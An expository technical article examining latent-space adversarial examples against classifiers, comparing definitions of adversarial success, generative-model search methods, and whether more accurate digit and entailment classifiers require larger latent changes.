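# Do Latent-Space Adversarial Examples Remain Meaningful Against Accurate Classifiers?

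## What is a latent-space adversarial example, and when is it meaningful?

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model err, although a person would read it easily. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the standard illustration, in which an image-recognition network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but labels a copy with pixel changes too faint to see as a gibbon, with high confidence.

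Most adversarial attacks on image classifiers alter pixels. To make a latent-space adversarial example, an attacker instead takes a generative model, a network that turns short lists of numbers into realistic images or sentences, and searches for a list whose output a classifier gets wrong. That output looks like something the classifier could be given in real use. But the search may change what a picture shows, and then the classifier's new answer is correct. If better classifiers force the search to go further, this problem becomes more likely as classifiers improve.

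### Digits, pixels and codes

A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns each input $x$ one label from a fixed list. A simple example is a classifier for handwritten digits trained on MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, each labeled from 0 to 9. Its test accuracy is the share of images held back from training that it labels correctly. LeNet, a small neural network from 1998, reaches about 98.7%. That figure is an average over ordinary digits, which were not chosen to expose the classifier's weaknesses, so the classifier may still mislabel many other possible images.

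A small-perturbation attack looks for those errors right next to an existing image. Starting from a 5 that the classifier gets right, the attacker wants an $x'$ with $\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$ and $f(x') \ne f(x)$. Under the most common measure of size, each pixel may move by at most $\epsilon$; where black is 0 and white is 1, digit experiments often allow 0.1 or 0.3. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, works out for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the classifier's training loss, and then moves all of them by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

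$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y))$$

The result is a 5 with grey speckle on it. The bound on $\epsilon$ keeps the change inconspicuous. It also ensures that the correct label is still 5, because no pixel has changed much, so nobody has to check the image by eye.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generative adversarial network on MNIST. Its generator $G$ turns a code $z$ of 64 random numbers into a digit image $G(z)$. A second network learns to tell these images from real digits, and the generator is trained to produce images that the second network can't tell apart from them. The space of all codes is the latent space. Perturbing a classifier's own hidden activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute, is a different technique that is also called "latent". A third network, the inverter $I$, finds a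 code for a given image. A small change to the code might slant the digit or thicken a stroke, rather than add the speckle that a small change to the pixels usually produces. In one of their examples, slightly thickening the bottom stroke and thinning the stroke above it changes the prediction to a 2.

Nearly every way of filling the 784 pixels of an MNIST image looks like static. The images a person could draw with a pen form a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, called the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) illustrates it with one sheet for the 5s and another for the 6s. In EMNIST, a relative of MNIST, certain background pixels always have the same value, so an attack that changes them leaves the manifold. *OMG-ATTACK* (2023) formally defines the manifold of class $y$ as the set of images that a perfect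 judge would accept as members of $y$, and the data manifold as the union of these sets over all classes.

Nobody has a perfect way to judge whether an example lies on the true manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) points out that this manifold is unknown in practice, so researchers approximate it with a generative model. The approximation can be visibly inaccurate. For example, some of the letters that Stutz and colleagues generated, including an irregular "A", do not strictly belong to the manifold they were meant to lie on.

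An image of a 5 that moves along the manifold stays realistic but may not remain a 5. The sheets for different digits lie close together, so a path of plausible handwriting can lead from a 5, through some untidy shapes, to a good 6. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) already treated it as known that careful movement along the manifold can change an image's true label. An attacker who perturbs latent codes instead of pixels therefore gets realistic images but can no longer assume that the original label still applies.

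### Two definitions of success

Zhao and colleagues define their target without any answer key. Their search starts from the original's code, $I(x)$, and looks for the closest code $z^*$ whose image gets a different prediction:

$$f(G(z^*)) \ne f(x)$$

The adversarial example is the image $x^* = G(z^*)$, and the latent distance, $\Delta z$, is the distance between the two codes. The method uses no true labels, so it can run on unlabelled data. This choice is common. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) observes that much of the literature defines adversarial examples by a change of prediction, whether or not the new prediction is correct.

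Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, start from human judgement instead. They write $o(x)$ for the label that an oracle, in practice a group of people, gives to a recognisable image. An unrestricted adversarial example is any recognisable image with

$$o(x) \ne f(x)$$

This definition doesn't involve a starting image or a distance. In the motivating example, an attacker could put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also make a new, smaller one in a different font. The attack would work just as well as long as drivers still read the new sign as a stop sign.

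Suppose $x$ is a clear 5 and the classifier labels it 5. The search closes the open side of the lower bowl, producing a clear 6, which the classifier labels 6. Then $f(x^*) \ne f(x)$, so Zhao and colleagues' condition holds. But Song and colleagues' condition fails because the new label is correct, with $o(x^*) = 6 = f(x^*)$. If the classifier had still predicted 5 for the clear 6, that would be a real error, but a search for changed predictions would miss it. Wiyatno and colleagues also note that if the classifier was wrong about the original image, moving the image to the nearest decision boundary might correct the prediction.

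*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares three definitions of an adversarial example. "Prediction change" compares $f(x')$ with $f(x)$, "corrupted instance" compares it with the true class of the original, $o(x)$, and "error region" compares it with the true class of the altered input, $o(x')$. The definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and the alteration is too small to change the true class. Both conditions usually hold for a pixel attack with a small $\epsilon$. In a latent search, the first condition can be checked, but nothing guarantees that the true class stays the same.

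The gap can be large. Diochnos and colleagues work it out for a toy problem in which inputs are random strings of bits and the true rule answers "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. The classifier has learned a list of its own, of length $|h|$, while the true list has length $|c|$. The average number of bits that an attacker must flip to change the prediction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}|h| + 2^{-|h|}$$

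and the true rule does not enter into it. The average number of flips to a genuine error, if the lists differ, is at most $1 + \min\{|h|,|c|\}$. Take a true list of 10 bits and a classifier that has learned a bloated list of 100. Changing its prediction takes about 50 flips, yet a genuine error is on average no more than 11 flips away. Now give the classifier exactly the right list. Its prediction changes after about 5 flips, and no number of flips will ever produce an error. Judged by changed predictions, the perfect classifier looks ten times more fragile than the bad one.

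We can't infer the size of the effect on digit images from bit strings, but the same logic applies. If the generator can produce other digits, a prediction-change search against a perfect digit classifier will still return an image for every 5, and the classifier will have labelled every returned image correctly.

Zhao and colleagues partly concede this. They acknowledge implicitly assuming that small latent changes preserve the class, and in some cases they saw outputs that looked like another class. They reply that classifiers requiring such large changes are stronger, so the latent distance $\Delta z$ remains useful for comparing classifiers. That is a fair defence of $\Delta z$ as a measure, but it does not make those outputs classification errors.

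The error-region definition is not always used, mainly because it needs a label for every altered input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls it typically unmeasurable for that reason and uses the original input's label instead. As a compromise, Stutz and colleagues count an altered image only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. They try to ensure this by training a separate generator for each class, so that a generator trained on 5s should, in principle, produce only 5s. Song and colleagues similarly specify which class their generator should produce. Both approaches rely on the generator to produce the right class, which it can fail to do, so Song and colleagues had people check the outputs.

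### What a changed prediction can turn out to be

Suppose that the search starts from a clear 5 with a correct prediction and stops when the prediction becomes 6.

| What the search has produced | True class | Is the classifier wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly reshaped 5 | Still 5 | Yes: this is a valid adversarial example |
| A clear 6 | Now 6 | No: it has followed a real change |
| A shape between 5 and 6 | Ambiguous: careful people disagree | No clear mistake |
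| A tangle of strokes that is no digit | None | No right label was available |

A valid adversarial example is a recognisable input whose true class is clear and differs from the classifier's prediction. The 5 does not strictly have to stay a 5, because if the search produced a clear 6 and the classifier labelled it an 8, that would also be valid. In most studies, though, keeping the original class is the practical way to know the right answer.

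Whether an image belongs in the ambiguous row depends on who decides its class. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) use drawings of curves, and the classifier must tell whether a curve crosses itself. The latent code determines each curve by a formula, so a program can recompute the true answer after every latent change, even where the crossing is so tight that a person would hesitate. Such an image still has a definite class under this rule, so the classifier can be wrong about it. Kindermans and Staats call these errors "excusable".

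Song and colleagues had five people label each image as one of the ten digits, or as "N/A" if it was unrecognisable, and took the majority vote as the true class. They distinguish their examples from "fooling images", which look like nothing in particular but still receive a confident label. A fooling image does expose a defect, since a classifier should arguably not be confident about an unrecognisable image, but the classifier has not mistaken one digit for another.

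People or a known labelling rule should decide the true class, because another network, though easier to use, may share the weakness it is supposed to detect. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) scored its images with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a description, and tested whether the scores depended on which classifier was used to craft the attack. The paper concluded that the attack had probably affected the scores too.

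### "Meaningful" and "strong"

Zhao and colleagues describe their natural adversarial examples as "meaningfully similar, valid/legible, and helpful for interpretation". Each of these claims can be true without the others.

- *Recognisable.* A person can see what the image shows. The clear 6 passes easily.
- *True class preserved.* The image still belongs to the class it started in. The clear 6 fails, while a 5 under light speckle passes despite lying off the manifold.
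- *Informative about the classifier.* The change teaches an observer something about how the classifier decides. The clear 6 might pass here, since it shows a change that the classifier treats as the difference between a 5 and a 6, and a perfectly valid example might teach very little.

Some user studies test none of these. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), a recent attack through a generative model's latent space, asked eight people whether each image was "original or modified". That is a sensible way to test stealth, but the answers reveal little about the image's class. A smudged 5 is obviously modified but still clearly a 5, while a 5 turned into a neat 6 could pass for an original.

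"Strong classifier" can mean one that is accurate, with a low error rate on ordinary test data, or one that is robust to small perturbations. Developers can improve robustness through adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels, or establish it with a certificate, a proof that no change within $\epsilon$ can alter the prediction on a given image. Accuracy and robustness do not always increase together. In Song and colleagues' comparison, one digit network scored 99.5% on clean images after ordinary training and 98.4% after adversarial training, although adversarial training made it more robust.

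"Strong" can also mean trained on very broad data, as CLIP was on captioned images from across the web. A large dataset can still be narrow. Kindermans and Staats trained a classifier on some 66 million drawings, far more than most image collections hold, but every drawing was a curve from a single family of formulas. The classifier is highly accurate on those curves and was trained on nothing else. The distinction between breadth and quantity matters when the generator was trained on broader data than the classifier. The classifier may then get a generated image wrong because the style or setting was rare or absent in its training data, even though the object is perfectly clear.

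## How does a search through latent space find misclassified inputs?

Every latent-space search repeats a loop in which a program picks a code, the generator turns the code into an image, the classifier labels the image, and the program uses the result to pick another code. How well the program can pick depends on what the attacker can get from the classifier, which may be only the final label or also the probability of each class. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute gradients, which show how the classifier's scores would respond to a small change in each number of the code. The searches also differ in how they try to keep the true class fixed while the code changes.

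| Search | What it needs from the classifier | What should keep the true class fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest change | The predicted label | A short distance from the original's code |
| Synthesis from scratch | Gradients | The class label fed to the generator |
| Projected gradient search | Gradients, possibly from a similar classifier | A limit on the change in the code, often with a separate generator for each class |
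| Evolutionary search | Class probabilities | The class label fed to the generator |
| Attribute search | Gradients in one version, labels in another | Changing only features unrelated to the class |

### Searching outward from an existing image

Before they attack anything, Zhao and colleagues train the generator $G$ and the inverter $I$. They train the inverter by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x))-x\| \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathcal{L}\big(z,\,I(G(z))\big)$$

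The first term penalises any difference between a real image and the image generated from the inverter's code for it. The second penalises any difference between a random code and the code the inverter recovers from its generated image. This encourages the inverter to produce codes like those the generator was trained on, which come from a normal distribution. For images, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary distance between the two codes and $\lambda$ is 1.

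The search for a test image $x$ starts at $z' = I(x)$ and aims for

$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z - z'\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

Because the method assumes access to nothing but predicted labels, it works by random sampling. The basic version, iterative stochastic search, goes as follows:

1. Set the radius $r$ to 0.
2. Draw $N$ random codes whose distance from $z'$ lies between $r$ and $r+\Delta r$.
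3. Decode each code and get the classifier's label for the image.
4. If every label equals $f(x)$, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return the closest code whose label differs.

For images, Zhao and colleagues set $N$ to 5,000 and $\Delta r$ to 0.01. These settings can require a large number of queries. If the first change appears at a distance of 1.5, the search has gone through 150 rings and made 750,000 queries.

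Their faster version, hybrid shrinking search, works from the outside in. It samples a wide ball around $z'$, keeps the closest code that changes the prediction, shrinks the ball to that distance and samples again. If a round finds nothing, the search discards the inner part of the range and draws its next $N$ samples from the rest. Once the remaining range is narrower than $\Delta r$, the search moves inward from the best code in small steps and stops after a set number of failed steps in a row. Zhao and colleagues report that this version gets similar results about four times faster.

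Both versions of the search can miss a closer code, so the distance they return is an upper bound on the true minimum. Zhao and colleagues describe both as guaranteed to find an adversary, which assumes that the generator can produce an image with a different label within the search range. A generator of all ten digits nearly always can, so we learn very little about the classifier from even a success rate close to 100%, and the latent distance is the informative result.

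Zhao and colleagues illustrate the advantage of a latent search over a pixel search with points scattered along a curve and a classifier whose boundary is a horizontal line. The pixel search finds the nearest point with a different label, which lies directly above the starting point, where no data occur. The latent search follows the curve until it crosses the line, so it returns a point that could be real data.

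The search relies on the inverter to start it in the right place. Suppose the reconstruction $G(I(x))$ of a 5 has a nearly closed lower bowl. The search then starts closer to the 6s than the original is, and can find a misclassified input at a tiny latent distance even though that input differs greatly from the original. In the worst case, the classifier already gives the reconstruction a different label. Zhao and colleagues found they could improve their examples by fine-tuning the inverter's latent code while holding the generator fixed.

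*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) finds the code without an inverter, using gradient descent on $|G(z)-x|$, in an attack on Defense-GAN. This defence replaces each input with a similar image from a GAN before classifying it, and finds the replacement by the same kind of descent from several random starts. The paper concluded that Defense-GAN often fails to recognise adversarial images that lie on the generator's manifold, so inversion can fail even when a good code exists.

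Sentences need an additional stage because words are discrete. An encoder turns the sentence into 300 numbers, and the inverter maps these to a code of 100 numbers. Each time the search changes the code, a decoder produces a new sentence. Starting from a sentence about a man playing an electric guitar on stage, Zhao and colleagues got sentences in which he plays an acoustic guitar, an accordion, or "with an elephant". All of them are grammatical. Whether they still belong to the same class as the original depends on the task, and closeness in latent space doesn't guarantee that they do.

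The search condition doesn't have to involve a class. In an October 2017 test on Google Translate, the condition was that the German translation contain "stehen" (to stand). Starting from a sentence about a man and woman sitting on the sidewalk, the search found one in which they stand on a bench, which Google translated correctly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the search met its condition without finding an error, and they suggest using such examples to help people learn a language.

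### Drawing a new image of a chosen class

Song and colleagues don't start from an original image, so they don't need an inverter. They train a class-conditional GAN, whose generator $g(z,y)$ takes a code and a label. The GAN includes an auxiliary classifier $c$ that learns to predict the labels of real and generated images. The training loss penalizes the generator when $c$ doesn't predict the requested label for its output, so the generator learns to draw a 3 when the label is 3.

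The attacker then chooses a source class for the image and a wrong target class for the prediction, draws a random code $z^0$, and uses gradients to adjust the code until this loss is low:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z,y_{\text{source}}))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\}$$

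$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z,y_{\text{source}}))$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the attacked classifier grows more confident in the target class. $\mathcal{L}_1$ penalises changes of more than $\epsilon$ in any of the $m$ numbers in the code, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1 in the MNIST attacks. Song and colleagues include it because without it every search for a given class might end at the same image. $\mathcal{L}_2$ falls as the auxiliary classifier grows more confident that the image still shows the source class.

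The auxiliary classifier is meant to catch changes of true class. If the source is 3 and the target is 9, a clear 9 lowers $\mathcal{L}_0$ just as well as a 3 that the classifier mistakes for a 9. The auxiliary classifier should also classify the clear 9 as a 9, which raises $\mathcal{L}_2$ and pushes the search back towards 3s. This works to the extent that $c$ and $f$ make different mistakes. Song and colleagues hypothesise that the two are relatively uncorrelated, but both are networks trained on many of the same images. If both misclassify a clear 3 as a 9, $\mathcal{L}_2$ steers the search away from a valid adversarial example.

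Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 0 in every MNIST attack, so the auxiliary classifier, which had helped train the generator, played no part in the search. Only the label input and the limit on the code's movement kept a 3 from turning into another digit. For the house-number and face experiments, they set $\lambda_2$ to 100.

If a code doesn't fool the classifier after a few hundred gradient steps, their program draws a new $z^0$ and starts again, repeating until it succeeds. The classifier therefore gives every returned image a label other than the requested class, and the paper uses "success rate" to mean the share of returned images that people assign to the requested class. Against two certified classifiers, that share was over 86% for all digits together, but only 48.3% and 57.3% when the requested digit was 1.

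The generator doesn't always draw the class it was given, and the more accurate the classifier is, the larger the share of apparent misclassifications that are really generator errors. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit for 1% of random codes and the classifier misreads 0.5% of digits. The classifier's label will differ from the requested one in about 1.5% of images, and the classifier will be right in two thirds of those. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, it will be right in about ten cases out of eleven. These exact shares won't carry over to a search, because a search doesn't pick codes at random. But it selects for disagreement between the classifier and the requested label, and generator errors produce that disagreement just as classifier errors do.

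Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that the search will mostly find classifier errors. For a linear map with random, independent weights, they prove a bound on how much a small input change can alter the output on average, and the bound grows with the number of inputs. A generator has few inputs (the code) and a classifier has many (the pixels), so a small change in the code should change the classifier's output before it changes what the image shows. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. Trained weights aren't independent, and the average change across pixels is a poor guide to class, since closing one small gap in a 5 alters few pixels but makes it a 6.

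A hybrid search also adds a pixel pattern to the generated image and optimises the pattern together with the latent code. In the MNIST version, the pattern can change each pixel by up to 0.3, so the resulting image may no longer lie on the manifold.

These methods return one image per run. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) also uses a fixed class-conditional generator, but tries to map the whole region of codes for which the generator draws one class and the classifier labels it as another. It restricts the search to a box around the centre of the code distribution and trains a model on 650 sampled codes to predict which others are adversarial. It missed the fewest adversarial codes in all nine of its comparisons, but it also raised more false alarms.

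### Following the gradient from an existing code

An attacker who has gradients can also apply the standard pixel attacks to the code. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* does this with the fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent, which repeats the same step many times:

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(z_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\,\mathcal{L}(f(G(z_t)),y)\big)\Big)$$

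Each step moves every number in the code by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the correct label $y$. If that takes the code outside the allowed region, $\Pi$ moves it back to the edge. Computing the gradient requires backpropagating through the classifier and then the generator, so both must be differentiable. The method therefore wouldn't work on the random forest that Zhao and colleagues attacked, because decision trees have no gradients. When both are differentiable, a single backward pass gives a useful direction for the whole code, which random sampling might need thousands of queries to find.

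Many gradient searches use an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. The encoder supplies the starting code, and the decoder acts as the generator. Unlike the nearest-change search, a gradient search with a fixed limit can fail, so its success rate across images is informative about the classifier. Changes of class still count as successes, unless something else prevents them.

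Besides using a separate generator for each class, Stutz and colleagues keep each of the ten numbers in the code between −2 and 2. About 95% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall in that range, so the limit keeps the search among codes like those the decoder was trained on. Without the limit, a search that rewards errors could easily reach a code full of 6s, from which the decoder was never trained to draw a recognisable letter. For the synthetic letters in their FONTS data, where they know the process that produces each image, the search gives clear transformations of the original. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the decoder's weaknesses visibly limit the quality of the images.

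If the classifier's weights are secret, the attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate, a different classifier for the same task, and hope that the resulting input fools the real one too. *Latent Transfer Attack* does this through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) avoids the need to know an image's true class by searching for two latent codes whose images are nearly identical but get different predictions. If nearly identical images belong to the same class, at least one of the predictions must be wrong. However, this search finds only errors right next to a decision boundary. It would miss an error such as a classifier misclassifying all slanted 7s in the same way, and finding natural failures of that sort is much of the reason for searching latent space.

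### Evolving codes from class probabilities

An evolutionary search can work from a classifier's class probabilities, without its gradients. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) starts with 50 random codes and a requested digit $k$. A class-conditional GAN turns each code into an image of that digit, and a fitness function scores the classifier's response. The search picks each parent as the best of three candidates, swaps a run of numbers between two parents' codes, and adds random noise to some of the numbers. It repeats this for 400 generations. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it uses 100 codes.

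What the search finds depends on the fitness function. Write $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the two highest class probabilities and $p_k$ for the probability of the requested class. The two functions in the paper are then

$$f_1 = 1 - p_{(1)} \qquad\qquad f_2 = 1-\big(p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}\big) + 1 - p_k$$

Here is how they score four possible responses to an image requested as a 3:

| Classifier's probabilities | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
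|---|---|---|
| 99% "3", 1% "9" | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 50% "3", 49% "9" | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| 1% "3", 99% "9" | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% "8", 50% "9" | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The first function gives a confident error the same score as a confident correct answer. The second rewards errors, but it rewards near-ties more. A good classifier should also output a near-tie for a shape halfway between two digits, so both functions may draw the search towards ambiguous images. But the search also found confident errors. With $f_2$, the classifier misread 108,399 of the images requested as 3s, and in 22,976 of these it gave the wrong digit a probability above 90%.

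Nesmachnow and Toutouh report that 35% of the digit images and 75% of the CIFAR-10 images generated with $f_2$ were successful attacks. These percentages count every image made during the search, including the many descendants of earlier successes, so they reflect the search's yield more than the classifier's weakness. The figures are more useful for comparing search methods. Given the same number of evaluations, a local search with random restarts found 410,017 attacks on the digit classifier, and the evolutionary search found 523,273.

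The safeguard is again the generator's label. Nesmachnow and Toutouh chose the generators whose images other classifiers labelled most accurately. This is a sensible check on ordinary latent codes, but not on the unusual ones that a search looks for. They say all the generated images were "correctly classifiable by the human eye", but there were 1.5 million digit images for each fitness function, and the paper describes no test with human raters.

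### Changing only named features

Another approach limits the search to a few controls whose meanings should be unrelated to the class. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues attack a classifier that sorts CelebA faces as female or male with 99.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs. They edit the faces with generators $G(x,a)$ that take a photograph $x$ and a short list $a$ of attribute settings, such as eyeglasses or age. One generator, the Fader Network, trains its encoder to remove the attribute from the image's code, so the decoder has to get it from $a$. Turning up the eyeglasses setting should then add glasses without changing the rest of the face.

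The search uses the classifier's gradients to adjust $a$ and nothing else. Its loss is the lead of the original label $i$ over its best rival,

$$\max\Big(0,\; f(\tilde x)_i - \max_{t\neq i} f(\tilde x)_t\Big), \qquad \tilde x = G(x,a)$$

and reaches zero when another label catches up. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, but its search stops when the loss is zero, which makes sense only with the order given here.)

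On 500 test photographs, a gradient search that changed only the eyeglasses setting cut the classifier's accuracy to 52%. Changing only age cut it to 35%, and changing only nose shape cut it to 14%. Changing three attributes in one Fader Network cut it to between 1% and 3%. In the same tests, trying ten random settings for each photograph and keeping the one worst for the classifier left accuracy between 81% and 96%, so most of the drop came from using the gradient. The gradient helped less with AttGAN, another face editor. A gradient search over five attributes left accuracy at 70.4%, while random settings cut it to 32.8%. With a sixth attribute, the two methods performed about equally.

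More controls usually make an attack stronger, and Joshi and colleagues saw this in a synthetic experiment where they could vary the number of adjustable directions. But more controls also give the search more ways to change the true class. Both AttGAN searches could alter the moustache, which can affect whether people see a face as male, yet the accuracy figures compare each prediction with the original photograph's label. If the search adds a moustache and the classifier switches to "male", many people might agree with the classifier. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that attributes can't be perfectly separated, so even a control that seems harmless can change other features. If most people with glasses in the training photographs were men, for example, the eyeglasses control might also make the jaw heavier.

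Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, try to remove class information from the latent codes directly. Alongside the autoencoder, they train a second network to predict the class from the codes, and they train the encoder to make those predictions fail. They also penalize dependence between codes, so that one might control the thickness of a digit and another its rotation. Their search resembles the widening search of Zhao and colleagues but usually changes one code at a time, and it needs only the classifier's labels. In one example, changing the crookedness of a 7's horizontal stroke makes a LeNet with 99.1% accuracy misclassify it.

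One weakness of their method is that the decoder still needs information about which digit to draw. Training both rewards and penalises the encoder for passing that information on, so the separation is unlikely to be complete. As further protection, Wang and colleagues limit how far a code may move and reject any result whose structural similarity to the original, a standard score for comparing two images, falls below a threshold. They also require a minimum share of the sampled changes at that distance to fool the classifier, which filters out isolated flukes. But a 5 looks very similar to the 6 made by closing its lower bowl, so the threshold could accept that change and reject a 5 that merely leans further to the right.

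## Do more accurate classifiers require larger latent changes?

In both tasks where Zhao and colleagues compared classifiers, the more accurate ones required larger latent changes on average. For digits, they attacked LeNet and a random forest of five decision trees. Both attacks started from the same 100 test images, ten of each digit, and used the same generator.

The other task was textual entailment, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The search changes only the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues used 1,260 test sentences and three classifiers. One averages the numerical codes of the words, one (an LSTM) reads the words in order, and one (a TreeLSTM) also uses the sentence's grammatical structure.

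| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Mean $\Delta z$ | Share of inputs where it needed the largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
| Digits | LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |
| Entailment | Averaged words | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| Entailment | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

LeNet needed the larger change for 78 of the 100 digits (last column), so the difference in means is not due to a few extreme inputs. Zhao and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant (p < 0.0005).

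A random forest and a neural network differ in much more than accuracy, so Zhao and colleagues also compared similar neural networks with each other. They trained digit classifiers with a single hidden layer, first varying its size from 2 to 1,024 neurons, then fixing the size and varying the dropout rate, the share of neurons switched off at random during training. In both experiments, the mean $\Delta z$ followed a similar trend to test accuracy. They also trained 80 classifiers with different layer sizes, regularisation and amounts of training data, and found what they call a strong correlation between accuracy and mean $\Delta z$.

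They conclude that latent distance could be used to evaluate classifiers automatically when no labelled test data exist. This seems plausible for ranking similar networks on one generator. Estimating accuracy from $\Delta z$ is harder, because someone would first have to measure the accuracy of several classifiers on labelled data to learn how $\Delta z$ relates to accuracy. Even the ranking can fail badly, because a classifier that answers "5" to every image is right only about 10% of the time on balanced digits, yet no latent change will alter its prediction.

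### What the larger changes did to the inputs

In one entailment example, the search found an "adversary" for each of the three classifiers, but only one of them exposes a clear mistake. The premise is "The man walks among the large trees", the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods", and the correct label is neutral. Against the LSTM, the search changed the hypothesis to "The man is crying in the woods", and the prediction went from neutral to contradiction. That is an error, since a man among trees may well be crying. Against the TreeLSTM, the most accurate of the three, the search changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and the prediction again went from neutral to contradiction. This seems right, because a man walking among large trees isn't in a bed. The word-averaging classifier had wrongly labeled the original a contradiction, and changing "in the woods" to "at the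 woods" corrected its prediction to neutral.

Weak classifiers can have this problem too. Zhao and colleagues also attacked a network that distinguishes photographs of churches from photographs of towers with only 71.3% accuracy. Some changes that switched its prediction from "church" to "tower" sharpened a roof, but one turned a tree into a tower.

Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot study with human judges. For the digits, they picked 20 test images, two of each digit, and generated one adversary against the random forest and one against LeNet for each image. They collected 13 responses to each question. For entailment, they used 20 sentence pairs and collected four responses to each question.

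| Question | Less accurate classifier | More accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does the digit look handwritten? | 0.88 (random forest) | 0.71 (LeNet) |
| Which digit is closer to the original? | 0.87 (random forest) | 0.13 (LeNet) |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.86 (LSTM) | 0.78 (TreeLSTM) |
| Is the sentence similar to the original? | 0.81 (LSTM) | 0.58 (TreeLSTM) |

The second row is good evidence that $\Delta z$ tracks visible differences, because the classifier with the larger mean latent distance also had adversaries that looked less like the originals. The judges also found the latent-space images more natural than those from a pixel attack on LeNet 78% of the time.

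However, Zhao and colleagues didn't ask anyone which digit they saw, or whether the premise had the same relation to the new hypothesis as to the original. If the search had turned a 5 into a neat 6, people would still have rated it as handwritten, but as less similar to the original. The scores for LeNet's adversarial examples would look much the same whether they were distorted 5s that it misread or good 6s that it read correctly, so the study can't show that the true class stayed the same.

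Zhao and colleagues concede that large latent changes can alter the class, but point out that pixel attacks have the same problem when $\epsilon$ is large. One of the 8s in their illustrations may have changed class this way. But in a pixel attack, the attacker chooses $\epsilon$ in advance and can keep it small. A nearest-change search continues until the prediction changes, so how far it goes depends on the classifier.

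### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a latent code is a single number. Codes below 0 produce a 5, codes above 0 produce a 6, and people find shapes from codes very close to 0 hard to identify as either digit. The search starts at −1, and the classifier switches from "5" to "6" at a boundary $b$, so the nearest code that changes the prediction is just past $b$.

| Classifier's boundary | Latent distance | What the image shows | Is the new answer, "6", wrong? |
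|---|---|---|---|
| $b=-0.5$ | 0.5 | A clear 5 | Yes, clearly |
| $b=-0.05$ | 0.95 | A shape that is only just a 5 | Borderline |
| $b=+0.3$ | 1.3 | A 6 | No |

If codes are spread evenly around 0, a classifier's error rate is proportional to the gap between $b$ and 0. The classifier with $b=-0.05$ is then the most accurate of the three, but the one with $b=+0.3$ has the largest latent distance. That classifier mislabels the 6s between 0 and 0.3 as 5s, and the search skips these errors because the prediction hasn't changed there.

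So far it looks as if moving the boundary is enough to raise the latent distance. But a test set contains 6s as well as 5s. Add a second search that starts at +1. Its distance to the boundary is $1-b$, while the distance from −1 is $1+b$, and the mean is

$$\frac{(1+b)+(1-b)}{2}=1$$

for any $b$ between −1 and 1. With $b=-0.5$, for example, the distances are 0.5 and 1.5. Moving the boundary to its correct place makes the classifier more accurate without changing the mean at all. The rise that Zhao and colleagues measured across all ten digits therefore needs another explanation.

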